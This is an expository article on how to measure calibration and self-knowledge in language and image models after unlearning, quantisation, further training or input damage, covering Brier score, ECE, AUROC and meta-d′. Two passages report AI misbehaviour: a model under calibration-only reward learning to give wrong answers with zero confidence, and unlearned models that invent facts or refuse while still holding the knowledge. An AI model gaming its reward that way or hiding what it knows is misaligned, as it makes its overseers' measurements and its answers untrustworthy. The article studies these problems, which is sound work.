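A common correction, the Brier skill score, divides the Brier score by the outcome variance and subtracts the result from 1, so that a constant forecast at the base rate scores 0. The original also does worse than the copy on this measure, scoring −0.01 against the copy's 0, because the original's calibration error is slightly larger than its resolution.

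The same symmetry matters when developers use the Brier score in training. If a model's answers have probability $p$ of being right and it reports exactly $p$, its expected Brier score is $p(1-p)$. This is zero when the model is always right, and also when it is always wrong and reports zero confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) warn that a model trained only on calibration can learn to give wrong answers with zero confidence. They instead give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and subtract the Brier score in both cases. The expected reward at perfect calibration is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination.

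In Example 1, accuracy minus the Brier score is 0.49 for the original and 0.06 for the copy, so the original correctly scores higher. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another standard penalty for bad probabilities, would not work. A model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the 0 it would score by always being wrong and reporting zero confidence.

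### Calibration against refinement

The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration error but never a lack of resolution. In Example 1, anyone with a record of the original model's results can correct its confidence by replacing 0.95 with 0.85 and 0.75 with 0.55. No such replacement can give the copy resolution, because it reports the same confidence for every answer.

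This matters in practice when a user can withhold doubtful answers. If the user withholds the half of the original's answers with the lowest confidence, 85% of the rest are correct, compared with 25% for the copy, whichever half is withheld.

Statisticians call this ability to separate cases *refinement*, and some machine-learning researchers use the word for what AUROC measures. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (Singh, Bay and colleagues, 2021) argues that many methods for improving calibration reduce refinement. One of these methods, label smoothing, adds a penalty to training that pulls the model's output towards equal probability for every category. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so lowering their confidence in every answer reduces ECE, but it also brings the confidence scores of right and wrong answers closer together.

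One test used VGG-16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Label smoothing lowered ECE from 0.048 to 0.039 and the Brier score from 0.109 to 0.105, and accuracy rose slightly, from 93.7% to 94.1%. All three scores improved, but AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.76. On ImageNet, a larger set with 1,000 categories, AUROC fell much less, from 0.868 to 0.851 in a different network, and ECE got worse. So the size of the trade-off depends heavily on the data and the network.

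Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tested an extreme version of this idea. They measured a classifier's accuracy on held-out images, then replaced its confidence in every answer with that number, a method they call mean replacement recalibration. The classifier still picks the same category for each image, so its accuracy doesn't change.

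They tried this on a vision transformer, a widely used type of image classifier, with 10,000 ImageNet pictures for calibration and 40,000 for testing. The comparison includes temperature scaling, which Kadavath and colleagues used when they divided a model's raw scores by 2.5. Log loss is the average of the logarithmic score.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 85.14% | 0.094 | 0.227 | 0.65 |
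| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.57 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14% | 0.002 | 0.275 | 1.45 |

A method that discards all information about individual answers looks state of the art when judged only by accuracy and ECE. It got the same near-perfect result on two other calibration measures, one that groups answers differently and one that uses smoothing instead of groups. Chidambaram and Ge found that several influential papers, including early work on language models, had reported only accuracy and ECE or close variants of ECE. They argue that these two scores could not have shown that a method was worthless, but they don't claim that those papers' methods are.

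### Scoring every option

As a remedy, Chidambaram and Ge propose reporting accuracy and calibration error alongside an overall loss, such as the Brier score or log loss, and deriving the calibration error from that same loss. Subtracting the calibration error from the loss gives the *sharpness gap*, which for the Brier score is outcome variance minus resolution. They also plot this gap as a band around the usual graph of accuracy against confidence, and show how often the model reports each level of confidence. A model that always reports the same confidence then appears as a single spike with a wide band.

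They insist on calculating the overall loss from the probabilities of all the options, not just from whether the chosen one was right. If the loss in Example 1 were calculated from correctness alone, the original's sharpness gap would be 0.21 − 0.0225 = 0.1875, the same as the copy's, so the remedy would show no difference between the two models.

The full Brier score sums the squared errors over all four options and runs from 0 to 2. Suppose the original divides its remaining probability equally among the three options it rejects, and when its answer is wrong, each of those three is equally likely to be right. Its full Brier score is then 0.48, with 0.03 from calibration error and 0.45 from the sharpness gap. The copy scores 0.75, all from the sharpness gap, which is now clearly worse than the original's score.

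The full score works because it measures predictions of a different outcome, namely which option is correct. That depends only on the question, so the outcome variance is the same for every instance (0.75 if each letter is correct equally often), and damage cannot lower it.

Chidambaram and Ge prove that the two versions of the score can disagree as badly as one likes. Their example is a classifier that always favours a wrong option, by a hair. With 1,000 options, its confidence is about 0.001 and its Brier score on correctness is about 0.000001, while its full Brier score is about 1. On a four-option test, the same kind of classifier would score 0.0625 on correctness, better than either instance in Example 1. (Its ECE would be 0.25, so that score at least would expose it.)

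The remedy has two limits for language models. It needs a probability for every possible answer, which a stated percentage or a free-form answer doesn't provide. The full score also rewards accuracy directly, so it can show that a copy is damaged without showing whether the copy's confidence reflects what it still knows.

### Example 2: damage in one topic

AUROC exposed the guessing copy, but damage confined to part of a test can raise AUROC. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a test has 500 questions on law and 500 on medicine, with four options each. The original has confidence 0.8 on every question and gets 80% right in both topics. Its ECE is 0, and its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence never varies. Fine-tuning then wipes out a copy's medical knowledge and leaves its law untouched:

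| | Law | Medicine | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.525 on average |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.525 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The copy has lost half its subject matter, and its AUROC has risen from 0.50 to 0.78. All of the gain comes from comparing right answers in law with wrong answers in medicine. Within each topic, confidence still doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score on correctness gets worse this time, from 0.16 to 0.174.

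It is harder to say whether this counts as knowledge of the loss. The copy is less confident exactly where it is less able, so a user would be right to trust its medical answers less. Its lower confidence can't be explained by the questions being hard for both models, because the original's confidence on them was 0.8. The copy has self-knowledge if that only requires its confidence to follow how consistent its answers are.

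But the copy can look well calibrated without any mechanism that detects its loss of medical knowledge. The damage flattened the option probabilities, as in Example 1, and flattened probabilities automatically match a guesser's accuracy. The before-and-after contrast supports this explanation. Confidence fell by 0.55 both on the about 300 medical questions that went from right to wrong and on the about 25 that went from wrong to right through lucky guesses, so the contrast is zero.

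That zero isn't a fair test of the copy either. When every answer in a topic is a pure guess, all of them are equally likely to be right and no observer could rank them, so an AUROC of 0.5 is the best anyone could achieve within medicine.

Partial damage is more revealing. Suppose the copy still knows 100 of the 500 medical answers and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of 40%. If it reports 0.4 confidence for every answer, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC within medicine is 0.5. Anyone who knew the extent of the damage could supply the 0.4. If it reports 1 for the answers it knows and 0.25 for its guesses, its ECE is also 0, but its AUROC within medicine is 0.75. Only the second pattern requires information about individual facts.

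To tell whether the model knows about its loss or only produces flatter option probabilities, an experimenter also needs a second measure of confidence that those probabilities don't determine. The experimenter could ask for P(IK) or a stated percentage before showing the model any options. If this measure also falls on medical questions, more than the option probabilities has changed, though the cause could still be a habit of caution about the topic. If it stays at 0.8, the match between confidence and accuracy was a coincidence produced by the multiple-choice format.

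A good ECE can also hide the damage. If the copy in the table reported 0.525 confidence for every question, its ECE over the whole test would still be 0, although it would be far too cautious about law and far too confident about medicine. Researchers call such differences in accuracy at the same confidence level *grouping loss*. *Beyond calibration* (2022) found them in vision and language networks even after recalibration, and in one network they were larger than the calibration error. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found substantial grouping loss in large language models, which were more overconfident about little-known entities than about well-known ones.

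Scoring each topic separately is the obvious precaution, but it takes a lot of data. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports an overall AUROC of 0.88 for one confidence score. The AUROC was also 0.88 on the 10,541 answers from SQuAD, but only 0.6 on the 164 from TruthfulQA. The overall figure barely reflects TruthfulQA, and 164 answers are too few for a precise separate estimate, since the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 0.7.

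*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) ran into the same difficulty when testing 33 models on six subject areas of MMLU. Within a model, accuracy in an area was uncorrelated with AUROC in that area (r = 0.01), which suggests that lower accuracy alone doesn't weaken discrimination. However, half of the model-area combinations had 20 errors or fewer. When the researchers split the questions into random halves, a model's pattern of strong and weak areas in one half barely predicted its pattern in the other.

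### When damage flatters a model and when it does the reverse

Singh, Bay and colleagues note that if a model is overconfident in every group of answers, its ECE is simply its average confidence minus its accuracy. In Example 1, the original model's ECE is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. Damage therefore improves ECE when it lowers confidence more than accuracy, as long as the model doesn't become underconfident. The guessing copy's accuracy fell by 0.45 and its confidence by 0.60, so its ECE improved by 0.15.

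More invented cases show how differently damage can turn out:

| Effect of the damage | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output flattens to chance | 0.85 → 0.25 | 0.70 → 0.25 | 0.15 → 0 | 0.2125 → 0.1875 |
| Accuracy falls to meet an underconfident model | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.15 → 0 | 0.21 → 0.24 |
| Blanket hedging | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.70 → 0.55 | 0.20 → 0.05 | 0.25 → 0.25 |
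| Accuracy falls and confidence stays | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.70 → 0.25 | 0.15 → 0.60 | 0.2125 → 0.5575 |
| Output collapses onto one letter | 0.85 → 1.00 | 0.70 → 0.25 | 0.15 → 0.75 | 0.2125 → 0.75 |

Flattening can also make a copy look well calibrated on free-form questions. If its answers become nearly random strings, each has a probability close to zero and almost none are right, so both ECE and the Brier score on correctness are close to zero.

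An underconfident model can become better calibrated when damage lowers its accuracy, even if its confidence doesn't change. For example, it might report 0.6 confidence before and after the damage while its accuracy falls to 60%. Its Brier score still gets worse, because accuracy closer to 50% raises the variance of the outcomes.

Blanket hedging mostly affects stated confidence. A copy that has picked up a cautious tone may report 50% for everything while its option probabilities remain as sharp as before. The ECE of its stated confidence is then the gap between its accuracy and 50%, so the same hedging would look like good calibration on a test where it scores near 50% and bad calibration on an easier one.

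In the last two cases, by contrast, the damaged model looks as bad as it is, or worse. The copy that always answers "A" with full confidence has the same accuracy as the guessing copy and the same AUROC, 0.5, but its ECE is 0.75, while the guessing copy's is 0. ECE therefore depends as much on the kind of damage as on its extent.

Some evidence suggests that confidence often doesn't fall far enough, as in the model that Fu and colleagues updated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested image classifiers on pictures with increasing amounts of blur and other corruption, and both accuracy and calibration generally got worse. The study corrupted the pictures, not the models' weights, so it is only an analogy for a damaged model.

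The method used to estimate ECE can further bias the comparison in the damaged copy's favour. With a limited number of answers, chance moves each group's measured accuracy away from its true value, and ECE counts these deviations as miscalibration. Minderer and colleagues show that this bias depends on accuracy and tends to be largest near 50%. In one family of classifiers, whether more accurate models had better or worse ECE depended only on the number of groups.

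If 1,000 answers from a perfectly calibrated model are sorted into ten groups of 100, each about 70% correct, chance alone gives the model an ECE of about 0.04. The guessing copy's answers all have the same confidence, so they fall into one group of 1,000 when groups cover equal ranges of confidence, and chance gives the copy an ECE of about 0.01. The copy would look better calibrated than the original even if the original had no calibration error.

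Better calibration can be real even when accuracy drops. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with their combined reward. As a warm-up, they first fine-tuned one version on 500 examples with assessments of uncertainty written by another model. On five other datasets, the warmed-up version was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the version without the warm-up and 47.8% for the base model. The researchers suspect that the warm-up caused the model to lose some of its earlier knowledge. Yet its ECE was 0.18, the best of all the methods they tested, compared with 0.25 without the warm-up.

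This looks like Example 1, but flattening alone would have lowered AUROC, and its AUROC was also the highest, at 0.66 compared with 0.60. The pooling in Example 2 doesn't easily explain the result either, because the published figures are averages over the five datasets, which removes differences between datasets. Damage to particular topics within a dataset could still have raised AUROC. Ruling that out would require the scores for each topic before and after the warm-up.

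## What has been measured in damaged and altered models

Only measurement can show whether damage lowers a real model's confidence more than its accuracy. Researchers have altered models by deliberately removing knowledge, compressing the weights or continuing the training, but few have measured accuracy, ECE and discrimination together.

### Unlearning

*Machine unlearning* alters a trained model to remove the influence of particular training data, such as private records, without retraining from scratch. In *Calibration vs Decision Making*, Shukla and Modi (2026) measured its effect on calibration using TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, which a model can only have learned about through fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on all the authors, then used four unlearning methods to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them. The methods included DPO and gradient ascent, which adjusts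 the model to increase its error on the chosen material.

Each model then answered four-option questions about both the removed and the kept authors. Its confidence was the probability it gave the answer letter. The ranges in the table cover the four methods.

| Authors removed | Questions about | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | removed authors | 0.675 → 0.400–0.425 | 0.174 → 0.21–0.27 |
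| 1% | kept authors | 0.683 → 0.569–0.591 | 0.040 → 0.026–0.033 |
| 5% | removed authors | 0.705 → 0.505–0.530 | 0.082 → 0.052–0.129 |
| 5% | kept authors | 0.687 → 0.507–0.540 | 0.040 → 0.046–0.108 |
| 10% | removed authors | 0.672 → 0.206–0.534 | 0.068 → 0.046–0.245 |
| 10% | kept authors | 0.694 → 0.235–0.527 | 0.039 → 0.052–0.209 |

In Shukla and Modi's tests of unlearned models, accuracy fell in all 24 combinations of method, share removed and question set, while ECE improved in 6 and got worse in 18. They conclude that unlearned models stay well calibrated even though they lose accuracy on the removed material, but the lowest ECEs were for the kept authors, in the models that had lost only 1%. In those cases, accuracy fell by 9 to 11 percentage points and ECE improved slightly with every method. On the removed authors, ECE usually got worse.

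The other two improvements came from DPO, on removed authors. When DPO removed 10% of the authors, accuracy on them fell from 67.2% to 51.4% and ECE fell from 0.068 to 0.046. Differences this small are uncertain, and the smallest test set, for 1% removal, can't support any conclusion about ECE. Its accuracies are all multiples of 0.025, which suggests it has 40 questions. With so few, chance alone could give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE above 0.1.

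Unlearning also removed more than the chosen facts and did substantial damage to the models' capability. For comparison, Shukla and Modi fine-tuned a fresh copy on the kept authors only. It still got 55% to 64% of the questions about the removed authors right, perhaps because it had learned from the other authors what a right answer in this set tends to look like. Every unlearned model did worse than that copy. With 5% or 10% of the authors removed, accuracy fell about as much on the kept authors as on the removed ones.

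Two of the models scored close to chance, but neither resembled the guessing copy in Example 1. Llama-3.1-8B before any fine-tuning had no information about the authors and got about 26% right, but its ECE was about 0.52. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.78. The other model, produced by gradient ascent on 10% of the authors, got 23.5% of the questions about kept authors right, with an ECE of 0.209. On the same assumption, its average confidence was about 0.44. Its F1 score, which drops when a model rarely chooses some of the answer letters, was 0.155. Always choosing the same letter would give about 0.10 and choosing at random about 0.25, so this model probably chose one or two letters for most of its answers.

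Shukla and Modi did not measure discrimination, but they calculated the Brier score from all four options, and that gives a hint. Imagine a model with accuracy $a$ that always gives its chosen letter a probability of $a$ and divides the rest equally. It is perfectly calibrated but can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If each rejected letter is equally likely to be right, its full Brier score is

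$$1 - a^2 - \frac{(1-a)^2}{3}$$

On the kept authors, the model due to lose 10% of its authors beat this baseline by about 0.08 before DPO (0.410 against 0.487) and by 0.03 afterward (0.648 against 0.678). This margin is only a rough guide because it also depends on how a model ranks the options it rejects, but the drop suggests that confidence had become less informative about individual answers while ECE stayed near 0.05.

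The study was mainly about another weakness, reliance on *shortcuts*, which are words that happen to go with a particular answer in one dataset but have no bearing on the question. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, had found that language models with low ECE often rely on them. Shukla and Modi looked for shortcuts after unlearning with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a model's choice. They counted an answer as shortcut-driven if any of the ten words that most influenced it was also among the 5% most strongly associated with that answer across the dataset. In a question about how an author's family background influenced his writing about parenting, the flagged words were "does" and "about".

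The share of shortcut-driven answers about the kept authors rose from 85% to 92.5% with all four methods when they removed 10% of the authors, and hardly changed when they removed 1%. It is doubtful that unlearning caused the rise, because the share was already 80% in the model that knew nothing about the authors and 90% in the copy trained only on the kept ones, without any unlearning. The published shares are all multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if each came from 40 answers, in which case the rise is a difference of three answers. The paradox remains, because a low ECE does not show what a model's confidence is based on, but the evidence that unlearning makes it worse is weak.

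Multiple-choice answers also give little idea of what an unlearned model does when it writes freely. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares nine unlearning methods. One of its examples is Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from sale because of its cardiovascular risks. A model treated with RMU, which scrambles a model's internal representation of the chosen material, invented a description of the drug. A model treated with NPO, a method related to gradient ascent, produced a string of repeated tokens. Models fine-tuned to reply "I don't know" often did so, but they still answered many multiple-choice questions on the same material correctly, so they had kept knowledge that their refusals hid.

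One of their results closely resembles false calibration. The researchers added "I don't know" as an extra option to multiple-choice questions about removed material. Models treated with gradient-ascent methods chose it often, which looked like awareness that the knowledge was gone, although these models had lost much of their general ability. The researchers then replaced the option with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. In a further test, they moved the special option to a random position, and the high rates fell towards chance because the damaged models had favoured a position in the list regardless of the text there.

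Gu and colleagues propose a repair, ReVa, which fine-tunes an RMU-treated model to acknowledge that it lacks the removed knowledge. ReVa's rate of refusals that held when the question was repeated was nearly double that of the second-best method. This should make a model less misleading, but a model could get the same result by learning to refuse questions on that topic, without having any information about which facts it has lost.

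### Compression

*Quantisation* compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. It usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but earlier studies found that it affects confidence. In one, by Proskurina and colleagues in 2024, 4-bit quantisation lowered models' confidence in correct answers and raised calibration error, with the largest effects where the uncompressed model was already unsure.

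Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, tested whether these effects differ between subject areas. He gave the same 3,000 trivia questions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 16-bit form and compressed to roughly five bits per weight. He measured confidence as the average log probability of the answer's tokens. He reported AUROC and the M-ratio, which compares how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well it would be expected to, given the model's ability.

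| Subject | M-ratio, compressed | M-ratio, 16-bit | AUROC, compressed | AUROC, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.606 | 1.542 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 0.615 | 0.470 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 1.210 | 0.798 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 1.352 | 1.436 | 0.619 | 0.643 |

Arts had the lowest M-ratio of the four subjects in the compressed model and the highest in the 16-bit one. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the M-ratios in the two formats. The published values give −0.2, but the difference means little with only four subjects. The subjects ranked in the same order by AUROC in both formats, and AUROC changed by at most 0.04. He concludes that compression altered the ability measure that the M-ratio divides by and left discrimination largely unchanged.

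The comparison came from a failed attempt to repair the compressed model. In an earlier analysis of 5,000 other questions, science had been the model's weakest subject, with an M-ratio of 0.788. Cacioli therefore fine-tuned the model on 651 science examples meant to raise its confidence in correct answers. Cacioli also trained control copies on the same number of examples, drawn either from all four subjects or from geography alone.

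The training did change confidence, doubling the gap in average log probability between right and wrong science answers from 0.076 to 0.152. But the gap also grew to 0.123 and 0.133 in the two controls, and the discrimination measure behind the M-ratio fell from 0.663 to 0.544 instead of rising. None of Cacioli's four preregistered hypotheses was supported. However, the difference in the discrimination measure between the science copy and the all-subject control had a 95% interval from −0.46 to 0.42, so the study could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction.

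Cacioli blames the change of format, because he diagnosed the problem in the compressed model and tested the repair in 16-bit copies, where science was not weak. His table suggests a simpler explanation, that these M-ratios are mostly noise. On the new questions, science had the highest M-ratio of the four subjects in the compressed model too, so the diagnosis failed to carry over even without a change of format. Either way, this is weak evidence about damage, since he reports accuracy only for the 16-bit form and doesn't measure ECE.

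### Further training

Training a model on its own output damages it more slowly. In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia models, a family of open models of different sizes, on mixtures of ordinary data and text that the models had generated themselves. They deliberately did not filter the data for quality. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Pythia-6.9B on GSM8K for three rounds with 30% synthetic data, using the model from the previous round to generate new synthetic data each time.

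| Stage | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 24.1% | 0.08 |
| After round 1 | 23.8% | 0.14 |
| After round 2 | 21.3% | 0.21 |
| After round 3 | 18.9% | 0.28 |

After the first round, ECE had risen by 75% while accuracy had hardly changed. Du and colleagues therefore recommend ECE as an early warning. Across their experiments, when ECE rose by 50% or more, accuracy fell significantly in the next round 91% of the time. These rises in ECE preceded 87% of all such falls in accuracy.

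However, the paper gives two accuracy figures for what appears to be the same model, task and mixture after one round. One is 23.8%, and the other is 19.3%, which it marks as a statistically significant fall. The reported gap between average confidence and accuracy widened from 0.05 to 0.11 in that round. If accuracy was 23.8%, average confidence rose from about 0.29 to 0.35. If accuracy was 19.3%, average confidence ended at about 0.30, so nearly all of the new miscalibration came from lost accuracy and gave no early warning of it. In both cases, the damaged model looks worse calibrated than the original.

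Further training can also harm calibration without a clear loss of ability. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, sorted the training questions of OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, into ones that Llama3-8B could already answer and ones it couldn't. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on six sets of equal size, ranging from all new questions to all known ones. Calibration worsened as the share of known questions rose, and one-fifth was enough to make a difference. Accuracy showed no regular trend.

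The training curves suggest why. With known material, test accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising because the training kept rewarding higher probabilities for answers the model already gave. With new material, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 steps, the copy trained on new material was also better at discriminating between right and wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the copy trained on known material. The latter's average confidence was above 85% on both right and wrong answers.

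This may help explain the overconfidence that Fu and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B after its knowledge update, when the model also lost accuracy on held-out questions. The model could already answer 68% of the questions in that update, so it was trained mostly on material it knew. However, the two studies measured confidence differently, and neither tested the other's measure.

Leaving out known material does not reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues deleted a quarter of it, calibration improved on one dataset and got worse on OpenBookQA. Their method, CogCalib, keeps the known examples but penalizes high confidence on them, and it cut Llama3-8B's ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. One version of the penalty is label smoothing, which lowered AUROC in the image classifiers that Singh, Bay and colleagues tested. CogCalib's main evaluation uses accuracy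 and ECE, so it doesn't show whether the method also lowers AUROC.

### Damaged images instead of damaged weights

A model can also do worse because its input is poor. In *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested 40 models that handle both images and text. They asked the models questions about medical scans after adding blur, noise, motion and other faults to the scans at two levels of severity. Three radiologists helped set the levels so that a diagnosis stayed possible, and they discarded any image if the fault had removed the features needed to answer the question.

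Average accuracy on the damaged images was 36.6%, 3.0 points lower than on the clean ones. The researchers report that confidence stayed high and that the gap between confidence and accuracy widened as the images got worse. The average loss of three points is modest, though they describe it as a severe collapse in accuracy that the models failed to recognise. Their test for this pattern is also lenient, because a model meets it if its accuracy falls and the gap does not shrink. A model whose confidence fell by exactly as much as its accuracy would therefore count.

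Liu and colleagues calculated confidence from how consistent a model's ten answers were, using the same formula as Yax and colleagues. A model that misreads a blurred scan the same way every time is therefore scored as fully confident.

Unlike unlearning, degrading the images left the models' weights unchanged, so whatever produces their confidence was intact. The cause of the difficulty was also visible in the image, so a model could have lowered its confidence just by treating blur as a sign of difficulty, with no knowledge of its own abilities. Damage to the weights leaves no such trace in the question. If a model doesn't lower its confidence when an image is visibly poor, there is little reason to expect it to detect damage to itself.

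### How often damage has flattered a model

| Change | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (Shukla and Modi) | fell in all 24 comparisons | ECE worse in 18, better in 6 | not measured |
| Unlearning (Gu and colleagues) | fell to different extents, depending on the method | not measured | no AUROC; refusals partly spurious |
| Quantisation (Cacioli) | given for one format only | not measured | AUROC changed by at most 0.04 |
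| Synthetic data (Du and colleagues) | fell | ECE worse in every round | not measured |
| Known training material (*Towards Objective Fine-tuning*) | no regular trend | ECE worse | AUROC lower |
| Damaged images (Liu and colleagues) | fell by 3.0 points | overconfidence grew; no ECE | not measured |

None of these studies found the extreme case, a model that drops to chance and looks almost perfectly calibrated. A milder version occurred in 8 of the 24 unlearning comparisons, where ECE ended at 0.052 or lower although accuracy had fallen by 9 to 21 points. Anyone who checked only ECE would have missed the loss. In unlearning, it was more common for calibration to get worse as ability declined, which also happened with synthetic data and damaged images. These counts are not rates for models in general, since all 24 comparisons come from one base model and one set of invented authors.

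The original model's calibration explains part of the pattern, because damage can only improve ECE by much if the original is badly calibrated. Shukla and Modi started with a Llama model that had just been fine-tuned on the test material. Its ECE on the kept authors was already about 0.04, so damage could hardly have produced a large false improvement. Damage would be more likely to make instruction-tuned models look better calibrated, because those that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested had an average ECE of 0.193.

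The removal method also affects calibration. When 5% or 10% of the authors were removed, DPO left ECE between 0.046 and 0.052, while gradient ascent left it between 0.108 and 0.245. At 10%, gradient ascent also reduced accuracy far more, but at 5% the two methods left accuracy within about two points of each other, so the size of the accuracy loss can't explain the difference in ECE at 5%. DPO evidently lowered confidence by roughly as much as accuracy fell, and gradient ascent did not. Nobody has yet shown why, or whether the answers that became wrong after DPO were the ones that lost confidence.

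## Scores and control conditions that expose the failure

Most of the studies of altered models did not measure discrimination, and AUROC alone would not have shown what had changed in the models. A damaged copy's AUROC can fall because its confidence has become a worse guide to what it knows, or because it knows less and its confidence is based on less information. Signal detection theory, developed to study human perceptual judgements under uncertainty, offers a way to distinguish these causes.

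### Ability and criterion

For a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether someone has deleted the word "the" from a sentence, the theory assumes that each sentence gives the model some amount of evidence for a deletion. This amount follows one bell curve for altered sentences and another, centered lower, for intact ones. The model answers "deleted" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the *criterion*.

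The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is *d′* ("d-prime"). It measures how well the model can tell the two kinds of sentence apart, and it follows from two rates. The hit rate (HR) is the share of altered sentences that the model calls "deleted", and the false-alarm rate (FAR) is the share of intact sentences that it calls "deleted":

$$d' = z(\text{HR}) - z(\text{FAR}) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z(\text{HR}) + z(\text{FAR})\bigr)$$

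Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. The value $c$ is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the peaks. A model with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30 has a d′ of 0.842 + 0.524, or about 1.37. Its $c$ is −0.16, so it leans slightly towards "deleted".

Accuracy depends on both d′ and $c$. A model with a d′ of 2 and a $c$ of 0 is right 84% of the time when both kinds of sentence are equally common. If $c$ moves to 1, accuracy falls to 74%, although the model can tell the sentences apart as well as before. So a fine-tuned copy that only favors one answer more than before can look as if it has lost knowledge.

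Changing the prompt can easily move the criterion, $c$. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, had GPT-5 decide whether sentences came from speech or from writing. With an ordinary prompt, its $c$ was −0.13. Telling it that one answer carried a high risk moved $c$ to −1.21, and the same warning about the other answer moved it to 1.00. In both cases the model became less likely to give the risky answer. Some of these warnings also changed GPT-5's d′, by as much as 41% in the deleted-word task, so the criterion wasn't perfectly separated from ability.

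### Dividing by ability

*Meta-d′* extends the idea to confidence. Imagine an ideal observer that bases its confidence on all the evidence behind its answers. Meta-d′ is the d′ this observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the model gave. Because meta-d′ and d′ are in the same units, one can divide them:

$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence ratings reflect all the evidence used to produce the answers. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, interpret a value of 0.7 as a 30% loss of that evidence between the answer and the confidence rating.

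Servajean and Servajean measured these quantities in DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which answered and then rated its confidence from 1 to 5. One task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and another was the deleted-word task. The last column gives the approximate AUROC of an ideal observer that has the same d′, has no preference between the answers, and can report any level of confidence.

| Task | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC | Ideal AUROC |
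|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Deleted word | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

DeepSeek's M-ratio is about 0.7 in both tasks, although AUROC alone makes its confidence seem almost uninformative in the deleted-word task. That task is harder for DeepSeek, which would lower even an ideal observer's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.70.

When d′ is large, confidence based on distance from the criterion easily separates right answers from wrong ones, because the evidence behind most right answers is far from the criterion, while the evidence behind a wrong answer has usually only just crossed it. As d′ shrinks, the evidence behind right answers moves closer to the criterion too. At a d′ of 0, the distances have the same distribution for right and wrong answers. Fleming and Lau point out that the right answers are then correct only by chance, so introspection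 could not identify them.

A damaged copy should therefore have a lower AUROC even if it uses the evidence it has as well as the original did. Across the nine combinations of model and task that Servajean and Servajean tested, AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9. AUROC and M-ratio can rank results in opposite orders. DeepSeek judging positive and negative text had a higher AUROC than Mistral-Medium-2508 judging speech and writing (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

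### Where the M-ratio fails

The M-ratio is least reliable for badly damaged copies. A copy that only guesses has a d′ of 0, so the ratio is undefined. If a copy's d′ and meta-d′ are both 0.1, an error of 0.2 in estimating meta-d′ can put the ratio anywhere from −1 to 3. Fleming and Lau knew of the problem and suggested taking the ratio's logarithm or using the difference, meta-d′ − d′, instead. The logarithm is undefined when the estimate is negative. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, found that the difference depends heavily on task performance, much more than the ratio does.

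The measure also assumes a choice between two answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that an earlier version of the paper reported M-ratios for open-ended trivia questions, which offer no such choice, by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two categories and the level of confidence as the response. This derives both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio stays near 1, and any departure reflects the shapes of the curves instead of how well the model uses its evidence. Cacioli has since dropped those results. The M-ratios in Cacioli's quantisation study appear to be calculated the same way, which is another reason to rely on that study's AUROCs.

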